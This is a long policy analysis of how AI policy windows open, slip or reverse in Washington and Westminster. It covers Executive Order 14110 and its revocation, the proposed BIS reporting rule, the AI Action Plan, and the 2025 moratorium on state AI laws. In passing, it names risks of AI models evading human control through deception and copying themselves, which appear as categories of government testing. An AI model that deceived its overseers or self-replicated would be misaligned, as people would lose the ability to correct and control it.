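# Unscheduled, delayed and reversed AI policy windows in the United States and the United Kingdom

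## Policy windows and how AI law is made in Washington and Westminster

A policy window is a limited period in which decision-makers are ready to act on a question and evidence can affect what they do. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why governments neglect a subject for years and then legislate on it within weeks. The idea fits several cases in American and British AI policy since 2023 awkwardly. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies on AI, in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill in May 2025, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 about seven weeks later. The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI, but two years later it had not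 introduced such a bill.

Researchers who hope to inform decisions like these may need months or years to produce a finding, so they need some idea of when a decision will come. How well they can predict this depends partly on how policy windows open in general and partly on each legislature's procedure.

### Kingdon's three streams

The standard account of policy windows comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He built on the 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises that model as one in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for deciding exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways.

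Kingdon sorted this activity into three streams, which Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022) carefully restate in *Travelling Far and Wide*. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem because an indicator worsens, an accident or crisis draws attention, or an existing programme disappoints. In the policy stream, specialists propose, criticise and recombine solutions, largely regardless of what is in the news. Proposals survive if they are technically feasible, affordable, acceptable to the specialists and likely to win a majority. The political stream consists of governments, parliaments, parties, interest groups and the perceived mood of the public.

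A crisis can open a window in the problem stream, and a change of government can open one in the political stream, but a window cannot open in the policy stream. Researchers therefore cannot create an opportunity with a strong proposal or a striking result unless it also changes what officials see as a problem. Someone has to connect the proposal to the problem while the politics allow it, and Kingdon called the people who do this "policy entrepreneurs".

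Attention moves between subjects quickly, while workable proposals for major change take years or decades to mature. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) therefore concludes that a solution must exist before attention arrives. Even then, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that most policy windows close before anyone can exploit them.

Kingdon's framework works better as a checklist than as a forecasting tool, because it lists what has to coincide but not when that will happen or how likely it is. Scholars have also used it loosely. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, of which 334 set out to apply it. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that scholars use its terms but define them differently.

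### How predictable windows are

Kingdon thought that many policy windows open on a schedule, as when laws come up for renewal, budgets recur or elections fall due. Other windows open after an airliner crash or a freak election result. He accepted that chance plays a part but called it a grave mistake to see the process as essentially random.

Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, tested this on Canada. He first drew four kinds of window out of Kingdon's work:

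- routine windows, which follow from fixed events such as elections and budgets;
- spillover windows, in which one subject enters through an opening made for a related one;
- discretionary windows, which individual politicians open by choice;
- random windows, which follow from crises and accidents.

He hypothesised that the more institutionalised a kind of window is, the more often it occurs. He counted mentions of six subjects in federal parliamentary debates and committees between 1977 and 1992: acid rain, nuclear power, Native affairs, the constitution, capital punishment and drug use. He then compared the counts with press coverage, crime and unemployment rates, elections, budgets, conferences of first ministers and speeches from the throne (the Canadian equivalent of the King's Speech).

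Howlett looked for random windows using spectral analysis, which breaks a series into waves of different lengths. A random series gives a nearly flat plot, and a cyclical one gives spikes. All six subjects had spikes. Mentions of acid rain, for example, rose and fell in yearly and half-yearly cycles. For discretionary windows, he tested whether press coverage or worsening conditions preceded mentions in parliament. Press coverage clearly did so only for capital punishment, with a correlation of 0.336 at two months, while mentions of drugs weakly followed crime rates. For spillover, he found a strong correlation between Native affairs and the constitution (0.523 in the same month) and a faint one between acid rain and nuclear power (0.103). Throne speeches correlated with mentions of all six subjects and budgets with five, and mentions clustered in the months before and after elections. Howlett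 concluded that routine windows are by far the most common kind, but cautioned that six subjects is a small sample.

There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. Soroka (1999), in *Policy Agenda-Setting Theory Revisited*, argued that the tests had several major flaws in their data, statistics and reading of Kingdon, and Howlett (1999) replied in the same issue of the journal. Howlett counted a correlation with an institutional event as significant above 0.072, which is about one standard error if the series has one value for each of 192 months. At the more usual two standard errors, only three of the six subjects still correlate significantly with throne speeches. The largest correlation with any institutional event, 0.272 between first ministers' conferences and the constitution, accounts for about 7% of the variation. All six subjects were long-running controversies, so the sample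 was unlikely to include a subject that arrived suddenly.

The calendar probably helps somewhat in predicting when a legislature will be open to new business, but much less in predicting which business it will take up.

### Getting on the agenda and settling the words

Howlett measured discussion, but a parliament can discuss a subject for years without deciding anything. Later work on Kingdon's framework distinguishes discussion from decision. Herweg and colleagues describe a "decision window", which opens once a subject has reached the agenda. The task is then to assemble a majority through package deals, concessions and persuasion.

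Evidence plays a different role at each stage because ambiguity differs from uncertainty. Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. Ambiguity means that people can understand the same situation in several ways, and more data does not settle which to adopt. For example, people can see a state AI law as consumer protection or as an obstacle to a national market, and measuring the law's effects does not settle which description to use.

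Ambiguity dominates while advocates are trying to get a subject onto the agenda. Cairney gives the example of tobacco control, whose advocates had strong science on the harms of smoking but combined it with appeals about children, estimates of economic cost and claims of a right to clean air. He advises against sending policymakers more and more evidence at this stage, because they have little reason to read it until they accept the problem it describes.

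Once a measure is in draft, the questions become narrower, such as how much computation must go into training a model before legal duties apply to its developer, which tests the developer must run, and who sees the results. Researchers can answer some of these questions with evidence. If a researcher has measured what models just below a proposed threshold can do, a drafter can use the result. The same measurement might have gone unread a year earlier, and a month after the vote it would be too late to affect that bill.

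The two windows can open almost together, or one can open without the other. The moratorium on state AI laws reached the agenda and a vote within weeks, as part of the same budget bill. The British government has had frontier AI legislation on its agenda since 2024 but has not published a bill.

### Four ways for a date to fail

Howlett's categories describe why windows open. Planning also requires a description of what happens to the date.

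| Kind of window | What happens | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Unscheduled | It opens with little or no public notice | The moratorium on state AI laws appeared in a House budget bill in May 2025 |
| Slipping | Officials announce it and then postpone it, once or repeatedly | UK ministers promised a frontier AI bill in 2024 and put it off |
| Reversed | It leads to a decision that a later government or legislature undoes | President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 |
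| Never arriving | Officials announce it and it never opens | The same UK bill, if ministers drop it for good |

The British bill appears twice because officials rarely announce that they have abandoned a promise, so nobody still waiting can tell a delayed window from one that will never open. With a reversed window, preparation may have produced evidence in time to affect a decision, but the decision did not last.

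### Washington

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one, and a successor can revoke it, at any time. Agencies can act on it only within powers that the Constitution or an existing statute gives them, and an order that no statute supports cannot override state law. If an order is revoked, a formal regulation issued under it stays in force until the agency repeals it through a new rulemaking, but guidance and unfinished drafts survive only if the new administration chooses to keep them.

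A statute lasts longer and is harder to get. Both chambers must pass the same text, and a minority of senators can prolong debate on most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Neither party has held 60 seats since 2023. Sponsors of an AI provision therefore look for a legislative vehicle, a bill that Congress is likely to pass anyway, often on another subject.

Budget reconciliation is one such vehicle. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs its committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by set amounts. The Senate may debate the resulting bill for at most 20 hours and can pass it by simple majority. But the bill must satisfy the Byrd rule, under which any senator can object to a provision as extraneous to the budget. A provision fails, for example, if it changes neither spending nor revenue, or if its effect on the budget is incidental to its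 policy aim. The Senate's parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on each objection, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. Drafters therefore tie regulatory aims to federal money. Once debate time runs out, senators can force votes on one amendment after another, and a simple majority can still remove a provision that satisfies the rule.

The annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, is not subject to the Byrd rule and still faces the 60-vote hurdle in the Senate. But it authorises military programmes and pay, and Congress has passed one every year since 1961. The House and Senate armed services committees write separate versions, and a small group of leaders and committee members settles the final text late in the year, often in December. Outsiders can guess the month with some confidence, but they cannot know whether the bill will contain anything on AI until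 the final text appears.

Much of the federal argument over AI concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can write a federal rule as a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or as a floor, which lets stricter state laws stand. A moratorium bars states from passing or enforcing certain laws for a fixed period, and can do so without a federal rule to replace them. Under a floor, evidence can still influence state laws after Congress has acted, but under a ceiling, the drafting of the federal statute may be the only opportunity to use it for years.

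Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill it has not passed by the end expires. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it has to go through committees and votes again, possibly under a different majority.

### Westminster

The British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of the House's timetable. A bill that ministers want will usually pass, so the main uncertainty for outsiders is whether and when ministers will introduce it.

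The best public sign of upcoming legislation is the King's Speech, which opens each parliamentary session and lists the bills the government plans. The list is not binding, so ministers can decide not to introduce a listed bill and can bring in others that the speech did not mention. Sessions also have no fixed length. Most last about a year, but the one that opened in July 2024 was still running at the end of 2025, so a researcher cannot infer the month, or even reliably the year, of a bill from a promise to legislate "next session". Bills that have not passed when a session ends normally fall. Ministers can ask Parliament to carry a government bill over into the following session, but not across a general election.

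MPs and peers who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills. In the Commons, a ballot gives 20 members priority each session, and the standing orders set aside 13 Fridays for their bills. An opponent can often defeat a bill on those days by talking until time runs out. Few private members' bills become law without government support, and ministers cannot use a carry-over motion to continue them in the next session. A private member's bill on AI is therefore fair evidence of parliamentary interest but weak evidence that a decision is near.

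Government amendments are a more likely source of surprise. When a bill that started in the Commons has passed all its stages there, ministers can still propose new clauses in the Lords, even at the report stage near the end. The Commons then considers only the Lords' changes, sometimes in a few hours. New clauses must fall within the bill's scope, which rules out the unrelated additions common in Congress, but a bill on a related subject may have room for AI provisions. A cyber security bill, for example, could include new powers over AI if ministers framed them as security measures.

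Such powers often leave the detail to secondary legislation, which consists of rules that ministers make under an Act of Parliament. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve the rules. Under the negative procedure, the rules stand unless one House objects within a set period, usually 40 days. Parliament can almost never amend the text under either procedure, and it very rarely rejects it. The window for influencing the wording therefore comes earlier, while officials are drafting the rules and perhaps consulting on them. The minister chooses when that window opens, and it may be a year or more after the Act has passed.

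## Executive Order 14110 and its revocation, October 2023 to July 2025

Executive Order 14110 lasted 448 days, from 30 October 2023 until President Trump revoked it within hours of taking office. Under the order, federal agencies surveyed AI companies, proposed a regulation and published several sets of technical guidance. It is the main American case of a reversed window. The agencies' work was at every stage of completion when the order was revoked, so the case gives some idea of which kinds of work survive a change of government.

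### What the order set in motion

The order filled 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Its provisions on "dual-use foundation models" mattered most to safety researchers. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition includes models whose developers have added safeguards against these uses.

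Applying that definition requires measuring what a model can do, and in 2023 there was no agreed way to do so. Biden gave much of this work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency within the Department of Commerce. Within 270 days, NIST had to write guidelines for red-teaming, a structured attempt to find a system's flaws, often by acting as an attacker would. It also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy had the same 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could generate nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and had to consult academics and outside evaluators where appropriate. Researchers in these fields therefore knew which agencies wanted their results and roughly when.

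Other agencies had dated tasks too. Counting from the signature, some of the main ones fell due as follows:

| Latest date | Task |
|---|---|
| 28 January 2024 | Commerce to require reports from developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters |
| 28 March 2024 | Treasury to publish a report on how financial institutions can manage AI-related cyber risks |
| 27 April 2024 | Defense and Homeland Security to complete pilot projects that use AI to find and fix flaws in government software |
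| 26 July 2024 | NIST to issue its guidelines on evaluation and red-teaming |
| About 23 December 2024 | White House officials to coordinate steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure |

The 240 days for mandating the infrastructure guidelines ran from their completion, so the December date assumes that Homeland Security took all of its 180 days to write them. On that timetable, the move from voluntary guidance to binding rules was due four weeks before the next inauguration.

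NIST met its deadline of 26 July 2024. That day, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), it published final versions of three guides, including the companion on generative AI the order had asked for. It also released Dioptra, free software for testing AI systems against adversarial attacks, and a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1).

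That draft came from the US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up inside NIST just after Biden signed the order. The order does not mention the institute, so revoking the order could not abolish it.

### The reporting duty, from order to proposed rule

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps presidents secure supplies for national defence. The Act lets the government demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support that defence.

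Under the order, companies developing dual-use foundation models, or intending to, had to tell the government about any current or planned training. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), how they protected the weights and the training process, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Until NIST's red-teaming guidance was ready, they had to report any tests they had run themselves on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

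A company cannot know what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order used computation as a stand-in for capability until Commerce set its own conditions. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that state legislators later used, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also applied to any tightly networked computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, or about five weeks if real training runs reach about a third of that capacity.

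Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing or planning such models. But a survey collects answers once, and the order required information "on an ongoing basis". BIS therefore needed a regulation, and it proposed one on 11 September 2024. The text in the Federal Register (2024) describes a quarterly procedure:

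1. A company emails BIS each quarter if it is training a model above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or plans to do either within six months.
2. BIS replies with questions on training plans, security, ownership of the weights and red-team results, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit it. If BIS wants something clarified, the company has seven days.
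4. A company with nothing further to report confirms this every quarter for seven quarters, after which it can stop.

BIS kept the order's threshold for models but raised the network speed required for a cluster from over 100 gigabits per second to over 300. It left biological models to a separate survey. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold.

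BIS would have kept the answers confidential, as the Defense Production Act requires, so outside researchers would not have seen them. Those researchers would have had only indirect influence, through the tests companies chose to run and NIST's guidance on those tests.

The public had 30 days to comment, until 11 October, 25 days before the presidential election. BIS asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, how to store the sensitive information, and where to set the thresholds. Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using computing thresholds. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November. BIS does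 not appear to have published a final rule or a notice of withdrawal since.

A final rule would have stayed in force after the revocation, but probably not for long if BIS had finished it only in the autumn of 2024. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can overturn a recent regulation by simple majority in both chambers if the president signs the resolution. The Congress that met in January 2025 could do this to regulations dating back to August 2024. BIS published its proposal after that date, 317 days into the 448 that the order lasted. To be reasonably safe, BIS would have had to propose the rule, take comments and finish it within about nine months of the order's signing.

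### Two orders in January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as he had promised during his campaign. Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025) called the repeal "not unexpected". The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), the text of the new order, revokes 78 orders and memoranda, including others on COVID-19 vaccination and sanctions in the West Bank. It gives no reasons specific to AI.

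The revocation immediately cancelled Biden's instructions to agencies but did not undo what the agencies had already done. Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review all actions taken under the 78 revoked documents. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which gave the AI part of this review to his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser.

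The second order (Federal Register, 2025) required these three advisers to look for anything done under the old order that might obstruct a new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever the advisers identified, as far as the law allowed. The order set no deadline for the review, but it gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on AI and the three advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

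President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) attributes the revocation to the order of 23 January, but that order already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

The reviewers do not appear to have published a list of their findings, so the only way to see the effect of the revocation is to trace what happened to each product of Executive Order 14110.

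### What ended, what officials rewrote and what survived

Revoking the order ended the reporting duty and left BIS with no instruction to finish its rule or send out another survey. It also removed the basis for the plan to make infrastructure guidelines mandatory. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to use it in the same way.

On 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced its two memos on how agencies use and buy AI with M-25-21 and M-25-22. Fortune (2025) summarised the old policy as requiring agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them. The new memos put more weight on adopting AI quickly, but the change was smaller than the language around the revocation suggested. M-25-21 merged two old categories, AI that affects people's rights and AI that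 affects their safety, into one called "high-impact" AI. Agencies still had to test such systems before using them and stop using those that did not meet minimum standards.

Agencies' annual lists of AI systems changed even less. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) bases them on Biden's order, the old memo and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites the same Act, but replaces the old memo with the new one and Biden's order with one from Trump's first term. Agencies would have had to keep compiling the lists in any case, because the Act required it.

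NIST's finished guides stayed available. They were voluntary, so companies could go on using them and no agency had to repeal anything.

The misuse guidance was still a draft when the order was revoked. The US AI Safety Institute had released a second version on 15 January 2025, five days before the inauguration, after comments from more than 70 experts. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the new version added appendices on measuring misuse risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cybersecurity. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what an attacker could already do without it. NIST kept the consultation open after the revocation. It updated the web page on 4 February and kept the original closing date of 15 March.

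The process then seems to have stopped. In December 2025, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still had no entry after the close of comments. Commenters outside NIST could not tell whether it had delayed the guidance or dropped it.

The Department of Commerce kept the US AI Safety Institute but changed its name and purpose. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors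 in adversaries' models and help to resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad.

Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The list of tasks partly supports both views. Research on whether models could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons still had an obvious audience in government. The audience was less clear for research on whether models could deceive their overseers or copy themselves, since Biden's order named both risks but the announcement of CAISI did not mention either.

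### The dispute over revocation

The administration mainly argued that the old order was burdensome. The White House described it as "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and warned that it would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the administration also charged that the order reflected ideological bias. Supporters outside government made similar points. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued in a post quoted by The Washington Times (2025) that solving most of AI's problems requires an ability to innovate faster. The education company DeepLearning.AI objected in a newsletter article, *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*, that Biden had tried to guard against hypothetical risks rather than actual ones.

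The claim about burden looks weak for the paperwork the reporting duty required. BIS estimated that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time, and BIS noted that all of them were well-resourced technology companies. But companies would also have had to disclose plans up to six months ahead, and BIS could have asked about matters beyond its published list. BIS also expected the number of companies to grow.

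The legal objection to the duty is more serious. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to keep industry ready to supply the armed forces. BIS argued that the Act covered AI because manufacturers already use it in aircraft, signals intelligence and cyber defence, so the government needs to know whether the most capable models are reliable and secure. That is a reasonable argument for a survey of military suppliers, but a more doubtful basis for permanent quarterly reporting on the safety of general-purpose models. Even someone who wants such reporting could think that Congress should be the one to require it. No court settled the question before the revocation.

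Defenders of the order can reply that the duty let officials count on advance notice of large training runs and on test results, even from companies that did not want to share them. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so a company can decline or withdraw. The administration itself also weakened the complaint that the risks were hypothetical. Four and a half months after the revocation, the Commerce Department described the risks of cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons as demonstrable, and these were among the main dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use model.

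### The AI Action Plan

While the review of the old order was under way, the administration asked the public what should replace it. On 6 February, 17 days after the revocation, the National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The public had 37 days, until 15 March, to submit responses of up to 15 pages each.

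The notice repeats the administration's complaints about Biden's order, but its suggested topics include the "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs", cybersecurity, risks, and technical and safety standards, so safety was still open for comment. The deadline was 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 15 March, the same as for NIST's misuse guidance, so someone with results on how to measure misuse could submit them to both.

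The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments on 21 March, and the count had passed 10,000 by the time the White House (2025) published them on 24 April. Companies and campaigners both submitted comments, and Lima-Strong (2025) began collecting their main points in *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* before the official release. Federal preemption of state AI laws was already among the subjects under discussion.

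Officials probably gave most of the submissions little time because there were so many. *Comments Received in Response to* (2025), from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, said the government would also consider the comments when it updated the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which covers federal research over the next three to five years.

The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, 181 days after Trump ordered it. The plan did not revive the reporting duty, but it kept more safety research than January's rhetoric suggested. It recommended a programme on interpretability (the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs), methods of controlling AI systems, and robustness to attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency would lead the programme with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan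 also recommended making these subjects a priority in the R&D Strategic Plan.

Under the plan, CAISI would work with developers to test their frontier models for national security risks. NIST and other agencies would support the science of measuring what AI systems can do and publish guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations. The plan also called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework.

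The plan's recommendations do not bind agencies, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out, but the three executive orders that accompanied it do. Those orders deal with ideological bias in the AI that agencies buy, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI. None of them covers interpretability or tests for dangerous capabilities. The plan named the agencies that should want such work but generally set no date by which they would need it. Biden's order, by contrast, made NIST's guidelines due 270 days after it was signed, so researchers could know the date in advance.

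## The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, May to July 2025

While the administration was still writing its AI Action Plan, House Republicans tried to block state AI laws through the budget. Tech Policy Press reported that on Sunday 11 May 2025, House Energy and Commerce Committee chair Brett Guthrie released his committee's part of that year's reconciliation bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The committee voted on it on 14 May and the full House on 22 May. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July, 51 days after it first appeared.

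Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had suggested the idea at a hearing a few days before Guthrie's release. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI* that the clause still surprised people who follow the technology industry and outraged state governments.

### The House clause

The first version barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. A later Senate text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), defined automated decision systems very broadly, to include any process based on machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that issues a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. This definition would probably cover an ordinary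 credit score.

There were three main exceptions, which the law blog Inside Global Tech described when the text came out. States could still enforce laws that:

- mainly served to make AI easier to deploy, for example by streamlining permits;
- placed requirements on AI under federal law, or under general laws that treated comparable non-AI systems in the same way;
- charged reasonable, cost-based fees or bonds on AI and non-AI systems alike.

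The second exception would have protected mainly older laws. A state could have kept using its ordinary fraud statute against someone who ran a scam with a chatbot. It could not have enforced a requirement that developers test whether frontier models could help make biological weapons, because no comparable requirement applies to other software. The clause barred only enforcement, so a legislature could still have passed such a law, but the state could not have enforced it until 2035.

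According to IAPP, Democrats on the committee tried and failed to remove the moratorium, and the committee advanced it by 29 votes to 24. The House Budget Committee voted the whole bill down on 16 May, then approved it two days later. Before the bill reached the House floor, Republicans adjusted the wording and, as IAPP noted, exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. The final House text, which the law firm DLA Piper quotes, applied to laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce".

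The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The vote is weak evidence of how much support the moratorium had, because members were voting on more than a thousand pages of tax, health and immigration measures. But any one of the bill's supporters could have stopped it by voting against it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it. By 18 June, opponents in the Senate were citing her as an ally, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025).

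### Cruz's rewrite

The House had placed the ban in a section that funded commercial AI for federal computer systems. That funding tied the section to the budget, but the ban itself neither raised nor spent money, and it applied to every state. According to a second article in Tech Policy Press, Democrats were expected to challenge the ban under the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budgetary provisions out of reconciliation bills. On 3 June, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised to do so, according to his office's release, *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025).

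Two days later Cruz's committee published a version that instead made the ban a condition of federal money. Congress had created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme in 2021, with about $42 billion to extend high-speed internet. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains that the Senate text added $500 million to this programme and tied the new money to a ten-year pause in state AI regulation. States could decline the money and keep enforcing their AI laws.

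The two sides disagreed about how much a state would risk. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Senate version restricted access only to the new $500 million, an average of about $10 million per state. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said that the text held all $42 billion hostage, an average of about $840 million per state. A state might well give up $10 million to keep its laws, but few could easily give up $840 million.

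The drafting gives some support to both. Under the last version of the condition, printed in full in the Congressional Record, a state that took none of the new money faced no restriction. But if a state took any of it and then enforced an AI law, federal officials could withdraw "grant funds awarded" to that state, and the wording did not limit withdrawals to the new funds. Many states were also still waiting for their original grants. On 6 June the Commerce Department had issued new guidance, which Cantwell said delayed their broadband projects further.

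The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised on 21 June that the conditional version complied with the Byrd rule. The following week she reportedly raised concerns that it could still affect earlier funding, and Cruz revised the wording again. After she accepted the clause, its opponents had to win a floor vote to remove it.

On 11 June the Democrats on the Commerce Committee asked for a markup, a session in which members debate, amend and vote on a text. Cruz did not hold one, so the moratorium clause went to the Senate floor without a public committee stage.

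### Five years, for about a day

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the senator whose vote mattered most. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the country music industry had championed, restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. On 18 June Blackburn appeared with Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington to oppose the moratorium, but over the weekend of 28 and 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise.

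Their amendment, number 2602, cut the pause from ten years to five. It also let states keep applying some kinds of general law to AI, including laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's safety online, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But these laws had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A company that objected to the ELVIS Act or a child safety law could have argued in court that the burden on its AI system was undue, and nobody could have known how judges would apply the phrase.

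Opponents attacked the deal immediately. Cantwell called it "Section 230 on steroids", according to *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, a release on the Senate Commerce Committee's site. Section 230 is the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Her staff also collected objections from outside groups, including the Writers Guild of America East and a coalition of more than 130 organisations, in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

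On the evening of Monday 30 June, while the Senate was voting on amendments to the budget bill, Blackburn withdrew from the compromise. She said in a statement to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". A few hours later, Cruz told the Senate that the compromise had been about to pass, that President Trump had called it "terrific", and that "the other side backed out". He blamed outside interests, and named China, the governor of California and the head of a teachers' union among the deal's opponents. Blackburn replied that there had been "problems with the language".

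Cruz then withdrew the five-year amendment and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's alternative by voice vote, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Her amendment, number 2814, which Cantwell co-sponsored, only struck section 40012, the part of the bill that contained the moratorium. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the section, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against. President Trump signed the rest of the bill into law on 4 July.

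### What 99 to 1 measured

The size of the majority was due in large part to the order of events. After Cruz withdrew the compromise, senators who wanted a five-year pause could no longer vote for one. They could only vote to remove section 40012 or to keep the ten-year version, which the clause's author had stopped defending. Cruz himself voted to remove it. If the Senate had followed his suggestion of a voice vote, there would have been no count.

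Cruz said the compromise would have passed easily, and he may have been right. Republicans held 53 seats and Vice President Vance could break a tie, so even if every Democrat had opposed the compromise, Cruz could have lost three Republicans and still won. If he was right, about half of the senators who voted to strike the moratorium would have accepted a shorter one a few hours earlier. But the Senate never voted on the compromise, and Cruz had an obvious interest in presenting the defeat as one senator's change of mind. His decision to withdraw it suggests that he was not confident of a majority without Blackburn, though he said he did so because many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter.

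Republicans were also under pressure to pass the rest of the bill. The Washington Times reported that at 6 a.m. on 1 July, about two hours after the AI vote, party leaders still did not have the 50 votes they needed. The Senate eventually passed the bill by 51 votes to 50, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation reported that removing the moratorium settled a major objection for some Republicans who were reluctant to vote for the package. Republican senators who liked the moratorium could reasonably have decided that keeping it was not worth endangering the tax cuts.

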